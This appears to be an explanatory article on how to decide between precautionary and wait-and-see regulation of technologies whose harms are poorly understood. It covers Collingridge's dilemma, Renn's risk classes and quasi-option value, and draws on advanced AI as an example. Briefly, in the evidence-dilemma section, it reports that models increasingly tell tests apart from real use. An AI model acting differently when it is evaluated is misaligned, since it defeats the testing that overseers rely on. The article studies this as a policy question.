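# Precaution or waiting for evidence: deciding about technologies whose harms may be severe and are little understood

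## The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence

Governments first have to set rules for some technologies that might do severe harm before anyone knows how likely or how large that harm is. Nuclear power, new industrial chemicals, genetically modified crops and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have all posed this problem. Governments can respond in two broad ways. Under a *precautionary strategy*, they restrict or slow a technology before anyone has established that it is harmful, and ease the limits as evidence of safety arrives. Most countries treat new medicines this way: a company may not sell a drug until its trials have satisfied the regulator. Under a *wait-and-see strategy*, governments let the technology spread and restrict it only once evidence of harm arrives, as with car exhaust. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, describes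 the sequence bluntly: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and the cleanup starts afterwards.

The precautionary and wait-and-see strategies overlap in practice. Drug regulators, for instance, keep collecting reports of side effects long after approving a drug. The difference is clearest when there is hardly any evidence either way, because the precautionary strategy then keeps the technology restricted while wait-and-see leaves it on the market.

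Either strategy can miss a danger, so it also matters how well a society copes when something goes wrong. *Resilience* is the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody foresaw. It differs from *robustness*, the ability to withstand threats identified in advance. A sea wall built to the height of the expected flood provides robustness, while spare hospital beds and backup power help in a flood, an epidemic or a disaster no planner thought of. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, argue that safeguards on AI will probably fail to prevent some incidents, and that societies should therefore strengthen critical infrastructure and institutions' ability to respond to new threats. Resilience limits the damage when a danger is discovered late, which makes waiting for evidence safer, and it may also let a cautious regulator ease limits sooner.

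### Who is waiting

The word "waiting" causes confusion in this debate because it can refer to either the regulator or the company. A regulator waits when it puts off restricting a technology that is already in use. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had this in mind when he warned in July 2026 that "the cost of waiting is rising", in remarks on AI quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A company waits when it delays deployment to learn more first, which is more clearly called *holding back*. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), leading AI developers have begun to hold back by restricting the deployment of models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves.

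Both sides can therefore appeal to the value of waiting. Supporters of wait-and-see would delay regulation, because a regulator who has watched a technology in use can write a better rule. Supporters of precaution would delay deployment, because a company that holds back can still change the design or drop it. The two arguments rely on different kinds of learning. *Learning by waiting* is knowledge that comes with time and research whether or not the technology is in use, as when toxicologists test a chemical on cells. *Learning by doing* comes only from deploying the technology or scaling it up. Delaying deployment yields the first kind and gives up much of the second, whereas delaying regulation can yield both but leaves the public exposed in the meantime.

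### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How sensible it is to act early or to wait depends partly on what people know at the start. The American economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction in 1921. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* summarises it as one between risk, which is measurable uncertainty, and uncertainty proper, which cannot be measured. The EU's European Environment Agency added a further category in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), arguing that loose use of "uncertainty" conflates different states of knowledge.

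With *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The agency's example is asbestos and respiratory disease. Researchers can use decades of medical records to estimate how many exposed workers will fall ill. With *uncertainty*, people know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Engineers of the first nuclear power stations knew that a reactor core could melt, but they had no long record of accidents from which to estimate how often this would happen, and the plants were too complex to calculate the probability reliably. With *ignorance*, nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe refrigerants for about four decades before chemists suggested, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, applies the word "ignorance" to cases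 where people know some, but not all, of the possible outcomes.

These labels describe what people know at a given date, so the label for a substance can change. In a set of slides, CHE (2013), an environmental health network, used asbestos as an example. Action in the 1930s would have been precaution against a suspected hazard, whereas action in the 1990s was prevention against a known one. The change can also go the other way, because a major redesign of a familiar system can make past operating experience a poor guide and move engineers from risk back to uncertainty.

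### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary strategy is related to a legal and political principle, the precautionary principle, whose English name comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and which now appears in many treaties. The principle has no single wording, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people have different versions in mind.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they would not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This is a fairly modest commitment. A government can still decline to act because the damage would be minor or the measure would cost too much, and states need to apply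 the principle only "according to their capabilities".

Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, at the invitation of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), goes much further, calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement sets no condition on what the measures may cost. It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent "rather than the public".

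The most useful way to distinguish weak versions of the precautionary principle from strong ones is by who bears the burden of proof. Under a weak version, such as the Rio Declaration's, whoever wants a restriction must show that the threat is credible and serious and that the restriction's benefits justify its drawbacks, but they don't have to prove cause and effect beyond doubt. Under a strong version, whoever wants to deploy the technology must show that it is safe, and the restriction stands until they do.

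There are positions between acting early and waiting for evidence. In 2002 the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions of the precautionary principle. In the weakest, uncertainty does not automatically rule out regulation. In the second, regulators keep an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm. The last two put the burden of proof on the proponent, who must show that the activity poses "no appreciable risk of harm". If the proponent cannot, the third version requires the best available technology and the fourth prohibits the activity.

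The participants at Wingspread had a serious argument for shifting the burden of proof. They held that existing methods of risk assessment give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims with the hard task of proving what caused any damage. The physicist Freeman Dyson objected in 2001 that the precautionary principle forbids people to balance costs against benefits. His objection is fair to strong versions of the principle but not to the Rio version, which includes a cost test. No trial can show that a product is harmless in every use and for all time, so a workable strong version needs an *evidence threshold*, meaning a decision on how strong the evidence must be before a government imposes or lifts a restriction. Weak versions need one too, since somebody has to decide when a threat is credible enough.

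### Collingridge's dilemma

Much of the difficulty lies in timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard account in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them while they can still change it, and that this is seldom the case. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change "has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

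A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on because its design is still changing, and many effects appear only when people build it into products, use it at scale and adjust their habits to it. Later, the technology is hard to change for mostly political and economic reasons, since firms, workers and customers have come to depend on it and resist changes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* pairs this with a related argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about natural resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fishery can sustain, and those who profit from fishing press for the optimistic end of the range. If this argument is right, people with a financial stake can distort how officials interpret the evidence as well as obstruct what they do about it.

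A precautionary regulator acts while the technology is still easy to change, and accepts that some of its rules will rest on bad guesses. A regulator that waits for evidence makes better guesses, but has less control over the technology by the time it acts.

Environmental regulation in the industrial democracies has shown that technology can sometimes be controlled, so the dilemma does not hold if taken literally. The *UCLA Law Review* article gives some reasons why. A new technology often does damage through well-understood mechanisms. A novel factory process, for example, may still emit familiar pollutants, which regulators know how to measure and limit. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the causes of a disaster are hard to analyse in advance, but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Control is hardest where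 the causal mechanism is newly discovered, where the danger depends on how people and governments react to the innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. Even where regulation succeeded, regulators usually lagged behind before catching up, which is good enough only if nature can absorb the damage or recover from it and nothing collapses in the meantime.

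### Two ways of being wrong

A government that decides before the facts are in can make either of two mistakes.

| | The technology is harmful | The technology is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The government restricts it** | Society avoids the harm | *False positive*: society loses the benefits for nothing |
| **The government does not restrict it** | *False negative*: the harm occurs | Society enjoys the benefits |

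Greater caution lowers the chance of a false negative but raises the chance of a false positive, and only better evidence can reduce both. How cautious to be depends on the loss each mistake would cause. Suppose a false negative would cause a loss of 90 units and a false positive a loss of 10, and the technology is harmful with probability *p*. The expected loss is then 90*p* from allowing it and 10(1 − *p*) from restricting it. The two are equal at *p* = 0.1, so a government that counts only these losses should restrict the technology once the chance that it is harmful exceeds one in ten, even though a technology just above that threshold is probably harmless.

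The sum requires a probability, which people lack under uncertainty and ignorance. It also treats the decision as final, although a government can lift a needless ban and can sometimes withdraw a dangerous product. Whether it can do so in time depends on what is *irreversible*, meaning what nobody can undo at a bearable cost within the time that matters. A false negative is much less frightening if a recall can correct it. A false positive can also have effects that last after the ban is lifted, if an industry has moved abroad or a line of research has ended.

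The two mistakes also differ in how visible they are. The European Environment Agency observed in 2001 that preventive action has tangible, short-term costs that fall on identifiable people, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. This would bias governments towards false negatives. But there is also a bias the other way, because a ban stops the use that might have shown the product to be harmless, and patients who would have recovered on an unapproved drug never learn that they lost anything. The agency's case studies were mostly of false negatives. It acknowledged this gap in its second volume, in 2013, where it set out to analyse false positives as well.

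### The evidence dilemma

In AI policy, this problem is now called the *evidence dilemma*. As Bengio and colleagues define it, the dilemma arises because general-purpose AI systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, gain capabilities quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures, which then become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel uses the same term but emphasises the danger of delay, because the evidence may arrive too late for the decisions that needed it.

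This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge argued that technologies become hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues add that bad early rules can too. Adoption is also faster now. The World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, the UN panel notes, whereas the chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million within two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Any period in which chatbots were new and easy to change was therefore short. Some systems, such as open-weight models, can barely be corrected later, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall them.

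Delaying a release to test a system is less informative than one would hope, because performance in tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous the system will be in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The evidence is solid for harms from AI-generated media, but for dangers that may come with future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and people disagree sharply about whether that is enough to justify restrictions. In 2025, several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models anyway, with additional safeguards.

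## Matching the strategy to how much is known

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent organisation that advises policymakers, has made one of the fullest attempts to work out which strategy suits which state of knowledge. In 2005 the German sociologist Ortwin Renn led the team that wrote its general framework, which covers dangers as different as food additives and earthquakes. In *White Paper on Risk Governance*, Renn (2008) argues that the choice of strategy should depend on the kind of gap in people's knowledge of a danger.

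### Four kinds of problem

Under the IRGC framework, officials begin by agreeing on what the problem is and looking for early warnings. Scientists then estimate the physical harm, while social scientists study what people fear and what the economic effects might be. Officials use these findings to judge whether the risk is acceptable (too small to need further reduction), tolerable (worth running for the benefits, provided someone reduces it) or intolerable. Finally, they choose measures, monitor the results and, if necessary, start again.

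The choice of strategy matters most for tolerable dangers and for those that people cannot agree how to rate. Renn sorts these dangers by the main difficulty in assessing them.

| Type of problem | Example | Strategy for the source of the danger | Strategy for whatever bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple**: causes and odds are well known | Car accidents | Routine rules, such as compulsory seat belts | The same routine rules |
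| **Complex**: many causes interact, but experts can largely untangle them | Oil platforms | Expert modelling | Robustness |
| **Uncertain**: large gaps remain after research | Long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species | Precaution | Resilience |
| **Ambiguous**: people read the same findings differently or hold different values | Genetically modified food | Public discussion and negotiation | The same discussion |

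A simple problem can still be a large one, as road deaths show. Ambiguity can also arise where the facts are clear. The statistics on bicycle helmets are straightforward, yet some countries require helmets and others leave the choice to the cyclist. Surveys on genetically modified food found that many people doubted whether rich countries needed it, a question that toxicology tests cannot settle.

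Renn's "uncertain" class is broader than the first section's definition of uncertainty because it also includes ignorance. Most real problems are mixtures, as IRGC (2017) acknowledges in a revised introduction to the framework.

### Why uncertainty calls for precaution and resilience

For a complex problem, engineers know roughly what a system will have to withstand, so they can add a safety margin. Renn gives typical safety factors of 10 to 100 for workers' exposure to a hazard and 100 to 1,000 for the public's. If large uncertainties remain, nobody has a reliable estimate to apply such a factor to. The regulator can still control how much of the technology is in use and how easily society can stop using it. This is why Renn recommends a precaution-based strategy for the source of the risk, aimed mainly at avoiding irreversible harm.

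This kind of precaution allows some deployment, so some harm may still occur. Because nobody knows what form it will take, defences against particular threats will not be enough. Renn therefore recommends making the people, buildings or ecosystems that would be harmed more resilient.

In the 2016 paper *Inclusive Resilience*, Renn reserves precaution for cases where further research cannot reduce the uncertainty, or can do so only in the long run. If a six-month study would resolve the uncertainty, it makes sense to run the study first.

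When the probability of harm is unknown, Renn would have regulators look at whether the harm is reversible, how long it would persist and how widely it would spread, which are easier to establish. A chemist can measure how fast a compound breaks down without knowing whether it causes cancer. If regulators know equally little about the health effects of two compounds, one that lasts for decades and travels on the wind deserves much tighter limits than one that decays within days and stays inside the factory.

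The next rule is to move in small steps and keep the power to stop. A company might grow a new crop in a greenhouse, then in one isolated field, and expand only if monitoring finds nothing wrong. Renn calls this learning by "restricted errors". Regulators should also plan for the worst case and check that any substitute is not more dangerous or less well understood than what it replaces.

Small steps protect people only if the harm shows up early and on a small scale. If it takes twenty years to appear, or appears only once half the world uses the product, every step will look safe. Regulators should therefore also check how long a harm might take to emerge. Renn reports that a German government advisory council on global environmental change includes delay among its eight criteria.

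These rules are much less strict than a ban on everything uncertain. IRGC, writing about synthetic biology (the design of biological systems not found in nature), warns regulators not to simply prohibit or restrict every development with uncertain effects.

### Six classes of risk

*A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (Klinke and Renn, 2002) divides dangers into six classes and names them after figures from Greek mythology.

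| Class | What people know | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Disaster is very unlikely but would be enormous | Large dams | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | The possible damage is known, the probability is not | Earthquakes | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Both the damage and the probability are uncertain | BSE ("mad cow disease") when it first appeared | Precaution-based |
| Pandora | Both are uncertain, and the effects would be widespread and lasting | Persistent organic pollutants | Precaution-based |
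| Cassandra | Serious harm is likely but a long way off, so people ignore it | Climate change | Discourse-based |
| Medusa | The danger is probably small, but many people fear it | Electromagnetic fields | Discourse-based |

In the Cyclops class, the probability of harm is uncertain but the possible damage is known. For example, nobody can say when the next large earthquake will strike a city, but engineers know what earthquakes do to buildings. Klinke and Renn therefore keep the ordinary risk-based strategy for this class, which includes improving estimates of the probability and preparing for the damage. In their view, precaution is justified only if the size or nature of the harm is also in doubt.

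### Stirling's matrix

In *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, separates these two kinds of doubt more clearly by asking how well people can define the possible outcomes and whether they have any basis for assigning probabilities to them. Combining the answers gives four conditions.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
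|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Ambiguity here means experts disagree about which options to compare, or which outcomes count as benefits and harms. One adviser may ask whether a genetically modified crop is safe, another whether it is worse than what farmers grow now, and a third whether it is the best option. All three can answer their own question correctly and still recommend different policies.

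In a 2010 article, *Keep it complex*, Stirling complained that governments and their advisers treat almost every problem as risk, partly because a single answer helps politicians justify decisions and manage blame. He wanted advisers to set out several reasonable interpretations, with the assumptions behind each. The Bank of England does something like this when it publishes the contrasting views of the people who set interest rates. When Stirling mapped expert opinion on genetically modified crops this way, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" in policymaking, although the minister in charge welcomed them.

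The matrix is better for ruling out methods than for choosing policies. According to the matrix, multiplying probabilities by losses makes no sense outside the "risk" box. But a regulator whose problem falls in the "ignorance" box still has to make a decision, whether by Renn's working rules or by a formal decision rule that needs no probabilities.

### Signs that people know little

To use any of these schemes, a regulator must first judge how much people know compared with how much they don't. Nobody can measure ignorance directly, but it has some observable signs.

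**Experts' estimates are far apart.** Stirling collected 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave a tiny margin of error, or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. The ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A regulator who had read only one of the studies would have thought the costs were more certain than they were.

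Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than disagreement, because expert committees often spend hours negotiating a single position. It is better to collect estimates before the experts confer, and to ask what the estimates are based on. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a confidence scale for climate science based on both expert agreement and the quality of the evidence.

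**Surprises are frequent.** Suppose forecasters give ranges for 20 future results and are 90% sure of each. About two results should fall outside their ranges. If eight do, the forecasters know much less than they think. Renn similarly says regulators should look for early warnings such as unusual events and gaps between what models predict and what people observe.

Regulators can check how well tests of earlier products predicted what happened after release. If those tests predicted poorly, a test that finds no harm in the next product is not very reassuring.

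#### Dangerous capabilities in a new AI model

A new general-purpose AI model may turn out to have a dangerous ability that its developer did not expect, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Surprises about abilities are common. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least", and earlier models had solved only 2% of them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25%. Developers can predict quite well how a model's average error will fall as they train it with more data and computing power, but not which skills it will gain. Forecasters could be just as wrong about a dangerous skill as they were about FrontierMath.

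Tests are also a poor guide, as Bengio and colleagues reported. The spread of expert opinion is harder to interpret, because some experts who disagree about restrictions may agree about the danger but differ over how much to give up to avoid it, which would be ambiguity. The developers could not rule out the biological danger in 2025, which is better evidence of a gap in knowledge.

Together, the signs put this risk in Renn's uncertain class. His working rules would favour offering a new model first through the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor use and cut off access. Publishing the model's parameters is a much bigger step because nobody can take them back.

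#### CFCs

In 1960, a regulator looking for the same signs of ignorance would have wrongly concluded that CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, were well understood. Nobody had thought of the danger, so there were no differing estimates of it. The gases had caused no great surprises, and they were as non-toxic and non-flammable in use as in the laboratory. The clearest surprise came only in 1985, when British scientists reported a loss of ozone over Antarctica that the models had not predicted.

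The traits of CFCs would have been more useful. Chemists knew that CFCs were extremely stable, which was one of their selling points, and the gases were escaping into the air all over the world. A regulator could have worried about their persistence and spread without thinking of ozone. But many harmless substances are also long-lasting and widespread, so these traits are a better reason for close monitoring and a gradual rollout than for prohibition.

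### Classifying what nobody understands

The case of CFCs illustrates a general objection to the framework. A regulator must classify the problem to choose the right strategy, but classifying it seems to require the knowledge that is missing.

Renn's main defence is that the classes describe what is known about a hazard, not the hazard itself. A regulator can notice that nobody has run a long-term study of a chemical without knowing whether it causes cancer. This defence works when people can see the gap in knowledge, but not in cases of ignorance, when nobody knows that a study is needed.

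A regulator can also treat the first classification as provisional. Renn expects that discussion among experts will sometimes reveal more uncertainty than the first assessors noticed. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, a study of how people deal with outbreaks, similarly describes how people may treat a disease as a manageable risk at one moment, while at another only ignorance prevails, "even if unacknowledged". *The social amplification of risk framework* notes that scientific progress can uncover new uncertainties as well as reduce old ones.

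Reclassifying a product helps only if the regulator can still act on the new classification, so the first guess should lean towards "uncertain" when a technology is new and its effects would be hard to reverse. Novelty is easy to observe, and *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a European Food Safety Authority document, identifies novel or complex problems as those most likely to involve uncertainties that assessors cannot quantify. With this default, the objection no longer defeats the framework, though some harmless new products will face unnecessary limits.

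Under the IRGC framework, agency staff can handle a problem classed as simple, whereas one classed as ambiguous calls for wide public involvement. The classification therefore affects who gets a say, which gives companies and campaigners reason to fight over it.

### Interconnection and feedback

Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators can justify precaution without knowing exactly what will go wrong, provided they know how harm would spread. Many AI products rely on the same few underlying models, so one defect can appear in all of them at once. Failures can also be linked in unexpected ways. For example, models that produce insecure computer code also tend to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If companies connect AI systems to power, water or financial networks, a failure in one network can set off failures in others. Errors can also feed back into later models when developers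 train them on text that older models wrote.

In such systems, they argue, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the cost of acting early grows by a steady amount. Suppose a fault in an AI system has done 1 unit of damage, and the total doubles every month until someone intervenes. A restriction would prevent the damage but cost 20 units a month. After seven months, the restriction would have cost 140 units and the damage would have reached 128. After eight, the restriction would have cost 160 and the damage would have reached 256. If there is only a one in ten chance that the fault exists, the expected damage still overtakes the cost of the restriction, but in the twelfth month instead of the eighth. A tenfold error in the probability therefore moves the crossover by only four months, which helps when nobody knows the probability.

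The same calculation can also favour waiting. If the regulator could detect the fault and stop it after four months, the damage would be 16 units, while four months of restriction would have meant a loss of 80. Harm that multiplies therefore favours precaution only where it is slow to detect or difficult to stop. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which border closures work early on, when information is poor, but do much less once the disease is widespread. The comparison is weaker for an AI system that its developer can switch off within hours.

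Acting early can also cause losses that grow over time. A ban, for example, could block a technology that other inventions would have built on. Kolt and colleagues have in mind measures such as extra safeguards after the interim results of red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. Their argument is therefore stronger for safeguards, whose burden is fairly predictable, than for bans.

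Interconnection alone doesn't justify precaution, which becomes appropriate when engineers cannot trace how a technology could lead to disaster. Klinke and Renn (2006) argue in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* that dangers whose effects spread across society overextend ordinary risk management. But IRGC uses large electricity grids as an example of a complex problem, which calls for expert modelling and robustness. An oil platform also has many interacting parts, and engineers can mostly model in advance how these could fail disastrously. For AI systems, Kolt and colleagues treat the degree of connection to other systems as the central question, and accept that AI in closed settings probably poses less severe risks. They leave thresholds for particular uses to future work.

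## The value of keeping a decision open

Renn advised regulators to move in small steps and keep the power to stop. Economists can calculate what that power is worth. The idea goes back to two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wilderness. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Neither the development nor the road could be undone, and people could expect to know more later about what they would be giving up.

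Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and then compared the totals. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this method approves too many irreversible projects, because it ignores the chance to learn more before committing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later counted himself among the "generations of benefit/cost analysts" who had used it despite this flaw.

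### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it does 120 worth of harm to society in the second period instead of yielding 10. Between the two periods, researchers will find out whether it is harmful, whether or not anyone is using it. Once people have deployed the technology, they cannot withdraw it.

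| Choice in period one | If safe (probability 0.9) | If harmful (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 120 = −110 | 10 + 9 − 12 = 7 |
| Hold back, then deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Hold back, with no prospect of learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because deploying in the second period without any news would be worth 9 − 12 = −3, so nobody should deploy then either.

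An analyst who ignores learning compares 7 with 0 and recommends deployment. But holding back is worth 9 when learning is counted, so deploying now is a mistake. The *quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before anyone has to make it. Here it is 9 − 0 = 9. Subtracting it from the apparent advantage of the irreversible choice, deployment, gives 7 − 9 = −2, so deploying now is worse than holding back by 2.

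The correction matters only for some values of *p*, the probability of harm. Deploying now is worth 20 − 130*p*, so the forgetful analyst approves whenever *p* is below 2/13, or about 15%. Waiting to learn more is worth 10 − 10*p*, which is better than deploying now once *p* exceeds 1/12, or about 8%. Between 8% and 15%, ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore favors deployment when waiting is better. Below 8%, society should deploy at once, despite the irreversibility and the possible loss of 120.

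### The general derivation

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in general form. Let *d* be 1 if people deploy the technology in the first period and 0 if they wait. *B*₁(*d*) is the benefit in the first period, and *B*₂ is the benefit in the second, which depends on whether the technology is then in use and on an unknown fact θ, such as whether it is harmful. E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability.

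If people hold back and will learn θ before choosing again, the value of their position is

*V*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}].

If they hold back and will learn nothing, they must choose on averages, and the value is

*V*\*(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}.

If they deploy now, they are locked in, so learning makes no difference:

*V*(1) = *V*\*(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)].

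The quasi-option value is *V*(0) − *V*\*(0). It can't be negative, because anyone who hears the news can still make the choice they would have made without it. (Formally, this follows from Jensen's inequality, since the maximum is a convex function.) In the example, *V*(0) is 9 and *V*\*(0) is max{0, −3} = 0, so the quasi-option value is 9.

Learning therefore either raises the value of holding back or leaves it unchanged, and it does not affect the value of deploying. This is the simplest case of the *irreversibility effect*, the result that expecting to learn more makes it best to commit to less now.

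### What the result depends on

**Irreversibility.** If people could always withdraw the technology in time, deploying now would be worth 10 + 9 + 0 = 19, compared with 9 for holding back. The information would be as useful as before, but early deployers could use it too, so it would no longer be a reason to hold back.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. If withdrawal fails with probability η, deploying now is worth 19 − 12η. This is more than 9 as long as η is below 5/6, so in this example deploying first is justified even if withdrawal is rather unreliable. The example favours early deployment, though, because it assumes that the news arrives before any of the damage. If a harmful technology had already done more than 100 of damage before anyone found out, holding back would be better even if withdrawal were certain to work. How far people can withdraw a real technology depends on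 its design and on who controls the copies.

**Expected learning.** A general hope that science will advance does not justify waiting. Suppose a study would detect a harmful technology with probability *s* and would never flag a safe one. Waiting for the study, then deploying if the result is clean, is worth 9 − 12(1 − *s*), or 12*s* − 3. If *s* is below 1/4, this is negative, so people should not deploy even after a clean result, and the study has no value for the decision. Waiting is better than deploying now only if *s* is above 5/6.

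Graham-Tomasi (1993) makes the same point more generally in *Quasi-Option Value*. News affects today's decision only if it could turn out either good or bad. If every possible finding would lead to the same action, the quasi-option value is zero. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

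The argument also assumes that we can learn about a technology without using it. Fisher and Hanemann call this assumption very important and defend it for wilderness, where biologists can find out whether a plant has medical uses by studying it, without clearing its habitat. Graham-Tomasi gives the opposite case of oil under a wilderness. Finding out how much oil there is requires some drilling, which undermines the argument. The argument therefore works for learning by waiting but may fail for learning by doing.

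The calculation does not depend on people disliking risk. The 9 and the 7 are plain averages, so someone indifferent to risk would still hold back. The "quasi" in "quasi-option value" distinguishes it from the "option value" that the economist Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. Weisbrod's option value is the extra amount people might pay to keep something available when they are unsure whether they will want it. That amount comes from risk aversion and can be positive or negative.

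The argument for holding back is harder to dismiss as timidity when it rests on the value of keeping a decision open. A company director who prides himself on taking risks then has the same reason to hold back as a nervous official, provided he counts the same gains and losses.

### How large it can be

Fisher and Hanemann tested the method on a wild relative of corn from the remote mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is a perennial, so breeders might use it to produce corn that farmers would not have to replant every year. Developing the land would have wiped it out. They invented some of the figures, including a 25% chance that preservation would bring any benefit.

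On these assumptions, the expected future benefit was $3.11 billion from development and $0.76 billion from preservation. The quasi-option value was $328 million. An analyst who ignored learning would develop the land for any net gain in the first period, while one who allowed for learning would require a first-period gain of more than $328 million.

Estimates of quasi-option value from real cases are scarce. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A positive quasi-option value is a reason to lean towards the reversible choice, but it may be too small to change the decision.

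### Epstein's condition

Arrow and Fisher's result is easiest to prove for an all-or-nothing choice. But regulators often decide how much of something to allow, such as how many tonnes of a chemical a factory may release. Graham-Tomasi notes that in such cases, without further assumptions, the irreversibility effect can fail and the quasi-option value can be negative.

In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition. Let *x* be the amount people commit to now and *p* their later belief about how likely harm is. For each *x* and *p*, there is a best future payoff they could expect. Epstein's condition concerns how the effect of a slightly larger *x* on that payoff varies with *p*.

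Better information spreads out people's possible later beliefs without changing their average. Someone who now puts the chance of harm at 10% will, after a perfect study, put it at either 0% or 100%. Suppose the marginal effect of commitment on future payoff, plotted against *p*, is concave, meaning that it bends downwards like a dome. Spreading out the beliefs then lowers the average effect. Each unit of commitment reduces future payoff by more, so people should commit to less. If the graph is convex, like a bowl, they should commit to more.

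The two-period example satisfies the condition. Early deployment makes no difference to the second-period payoff if people would deploy then anyway, but it leaves them with a loss if they would rather not. Its effect on that payoff is therefore the smaller of 0 and 10 − 130*p*, which is flat at first and then slopes downwards as *p* rises. With no news, *p* stays at 0.1 and the effect is −3. With perfect news, the effect is 0 nine times out of ten and −120 one time in ten, which averages −12. The difference is 9, the same quasi-option value as before.

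### "Act then learn" or "learn then act"

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied Epstein's condition to substances whose harm builds up with use, such as carbon dioxide in the air or asbestos in the lungs. People in their model consume a good in two periods. Some of what they consume in the first period remains toxic in the second. It adds to what they consume then, and they suffer damage in proportion to the total. At first nobody knows how severe the damage per unit will be.

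The paper then compared two societies that face the same danger, but in only one of them will scientists learn more about the damage before the second period. Should that society consume less now ("act then learn") or put off its sacrifices until it knows more ("learn then act")? The comparison left out irreversibility at this stage, so people could always reverse the build-up later by consuming less.

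The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much people should sacrifice now. They will be able to adjust their consumption to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off later and have less reason to make sacrifices now (the wealth effect). But because they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad, their future consumption also becomes more variable, which gives them a reason to set something aside (the precautionary effect).

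Which effect is larger depends on people's *risk aversion*, which is how much they dislike a gamble, and their *prudence*, which is how much more they save ahead of a gamble they cannot avoid. Economists measure both from a utility function *v*, which describes how well-being rises with consumption. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how quickly the benefit of an extra unit of consumption falls as people consume more. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how quickly that decline slows.

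Gollier and colleagues found that better future information justifies more prevention now only if people's prudence outweighs the wealth effect, which requires *P* to be greater than 2*A*.

#### Constant relative risk aversion

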